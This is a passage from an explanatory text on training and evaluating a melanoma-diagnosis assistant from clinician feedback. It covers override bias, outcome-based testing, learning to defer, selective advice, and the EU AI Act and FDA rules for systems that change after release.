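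Discarding every accepted suggestion and training only on overrides ensures that each example contains some of the doctor's own judgment, but it creates a new bias. Suppose the assistant suggests "clear" for 100 similar moles, and the doctors override it for 12 of them. Every override is a "flag", so a model trained only on overrides will learn to flag all such moles, although the doctors accepted "clear" for the other 88. Some of those 88 decisions came from careful examination, but the record doesn't show which ones.

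The work of Bhat and colleagues suggests that a writing assistant's log of accepted and rejected suggestions shows where the text came from, but not where the writer got the idea for a sentence she typed herself.

### Testing every update against outcomes

None of these records shows whether a decision was right. Before releasing a new version, the developers can test it on a fixed set of biopsied lesions that they never use for training. If the new version labels benign any melanomas that the old one flagged, they will see it in the test results, even if many doctors accepted the wrong suggestions. They need to check the results for each kind of lesion separately, because a model can improve overall while getting worse on a rare kind.

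Building such a set is expensive and sometimes requires extra procedures for people who are probably healthy, as when cleared patients are randomly selected for follow-up. The set also has to be large. With 100 melanomas, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 76% is a difference of four lesions, which could easily be chance, and a rare kind of melanoma might appear only two or three times. If the developers test dozens of versions on the same lesions and keep the best, they will select models that happen to suit those lesions. The set also becomes outdated when the clinic buys new cameras or starts to see different patients, so the developers have to add new cases while keeping enough old ones to compare versions.

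A test of the model alone also doesn't show how well people perform when they use it. The physicians in the GPT-4 trial gained almost nothing from a model that scored far higher than they did, and the mammogram readers did worse than usual when their tool missed a cancer. Sánchez therefore argues for measuring clinicians' performance with and without assistance.

### Learning to defer

Another approach, called *learning to defer*, assigns each case to the person or the model, whichever is more likely to be right. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with human oversight, where the model makes a prediction and a person accepts or rejects it. With deferral, the person decides their share of the cases without seeing a suggestion from the model that could sway them.

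The system needs a model that classifies lesions and a *rejector* that decides which ones go to the doctor. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, define the error that training should minimise:

error = P(model handles the case and is wrong) + P(doctor handles the case and is wrong)

Developers can train the two parts in stages, by making the model as accurate as possible and then training the rejector. They can also train both together, so that the model concentrates on cases the doctor finds hard. The earlier doctor who is better at facial lesions than at foot lesions can illustrate the difference. Suppose 60% of lesions are on the face and 40% on the feet. The model is too simple to learn both kinds well, and training can produce either of these versions:

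| | Facial lesions | Foot lesions | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version trained for overall accuracy | 90% | 50% | 74% |
| Version trained to complement the doctor | 60% | 85% | 70% |
| Doctor | 95% | 60% | 81% |

Training in stages picks the version of the model that is right 74% of the time. The doctor is better than that version at both kinds of lesion, so the rejector sends her every case, and accuracy is 81%. Joint training picks the version that is less accurate on its own. The doctor then reads the facial lesions and the model reads the foot lesions, and together they are right 91% of the time.

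Charusaie and colleagues proved that this advantage can shrink as the model becomes more flexible. For a model whose VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, is d, there is always some set of cases and some expert for which training in stages lowers accuracy by at least 1/(d + 1). This minimum loss is 10 percentage points when d is 9 and 0.1 percentage points when d is 999. A very flexible model can learn both faces and feet, so it gains less from specialising.

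Joint training also requires data that is harder to collect, because each example must include the lesion, the true diagnosis and what this particular doctor would decide without help. Training in stages needs her judgments only for the rejector, and can otherwise use the many lesions that have a diagnosis but no judgment from her. Charusaie and colleagues therefore designed a method that selects a small number of informative cases for the expert to judge.

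Deferral keeps the doctor's labels free of the model's influence, but she stops producing labels for the cases the model takes over. If the model reads every foot lesion, the clinic records no more human decisions about them, and only later outcomes can reveal the model's mistakes. The doctor also gets no practice with foot lesions. After a few years her accuracy on them may be well below 60%, and the rejector will rely on an outdated estimate of her skill. Perhaps most importantly, nobody checks the model's decisions before they affect patients.

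The selective advice that Noti and Chen tested is a compromise, because a person still makes every decision. They trained a model on 6,250 earlier predictions to recognise when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. In the new experiment, it showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases and made the right choice about whether to show it 74.1% of the time. The other 63% of decisions were free of advice about that defendant. The accuracy score in this table is 1 minus the average squared error, so 1 is perfect:

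| | No advice | Advice always shown after a first estimate | Advice shown when likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.781 |
| False alarms | 52.6% | 38.0% | 22.9% |
| Missed violations | 36.3% | 41.8% | 51.4% |

Selective advice gave the best overall score of the three, close to the algorithm's own score of about 0.80. It did so by greatly reducing false alarms, but participants missed more of the defendants who went on to break the terms of their release. At the skin clinic, where missing a melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy, fewer false alarms would not make up for more missed melanomas. The developers would have to train the advising model to weigh each kind of mistake as the clinic does.

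### Rules for systems that change after release

Article 15 of the EU AI Act directly addresses the contamination problem in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any that occur. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. The wording of Article 15 most clearly fits a system that updates itself while in use. It is less clear how it applies to developers who retrain a model separately and release each version as a new product.

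These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Software that diagnoses melanoma would probably fall under the 2028 date, as a medical device.

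In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. A 2022 law lets manufacturers instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, first issued in December 2024, recommends that the manufacturer describe its planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without applying again. Similarly, under the EU Act, changes that a developer specified in the original assessment do not require a new one.

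In such a plan, the clinic's developers could specify which decisions they will train on and commit to testing every update on a fixed set of cases with biopsy results, where it must reach a minimum sensitivity. Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's guidance sets a minimum share of unassisted cases or a limit on how often doctors may follow suggestions without checking them, so the developers would have to choose those numbers and justify them to the regulator.
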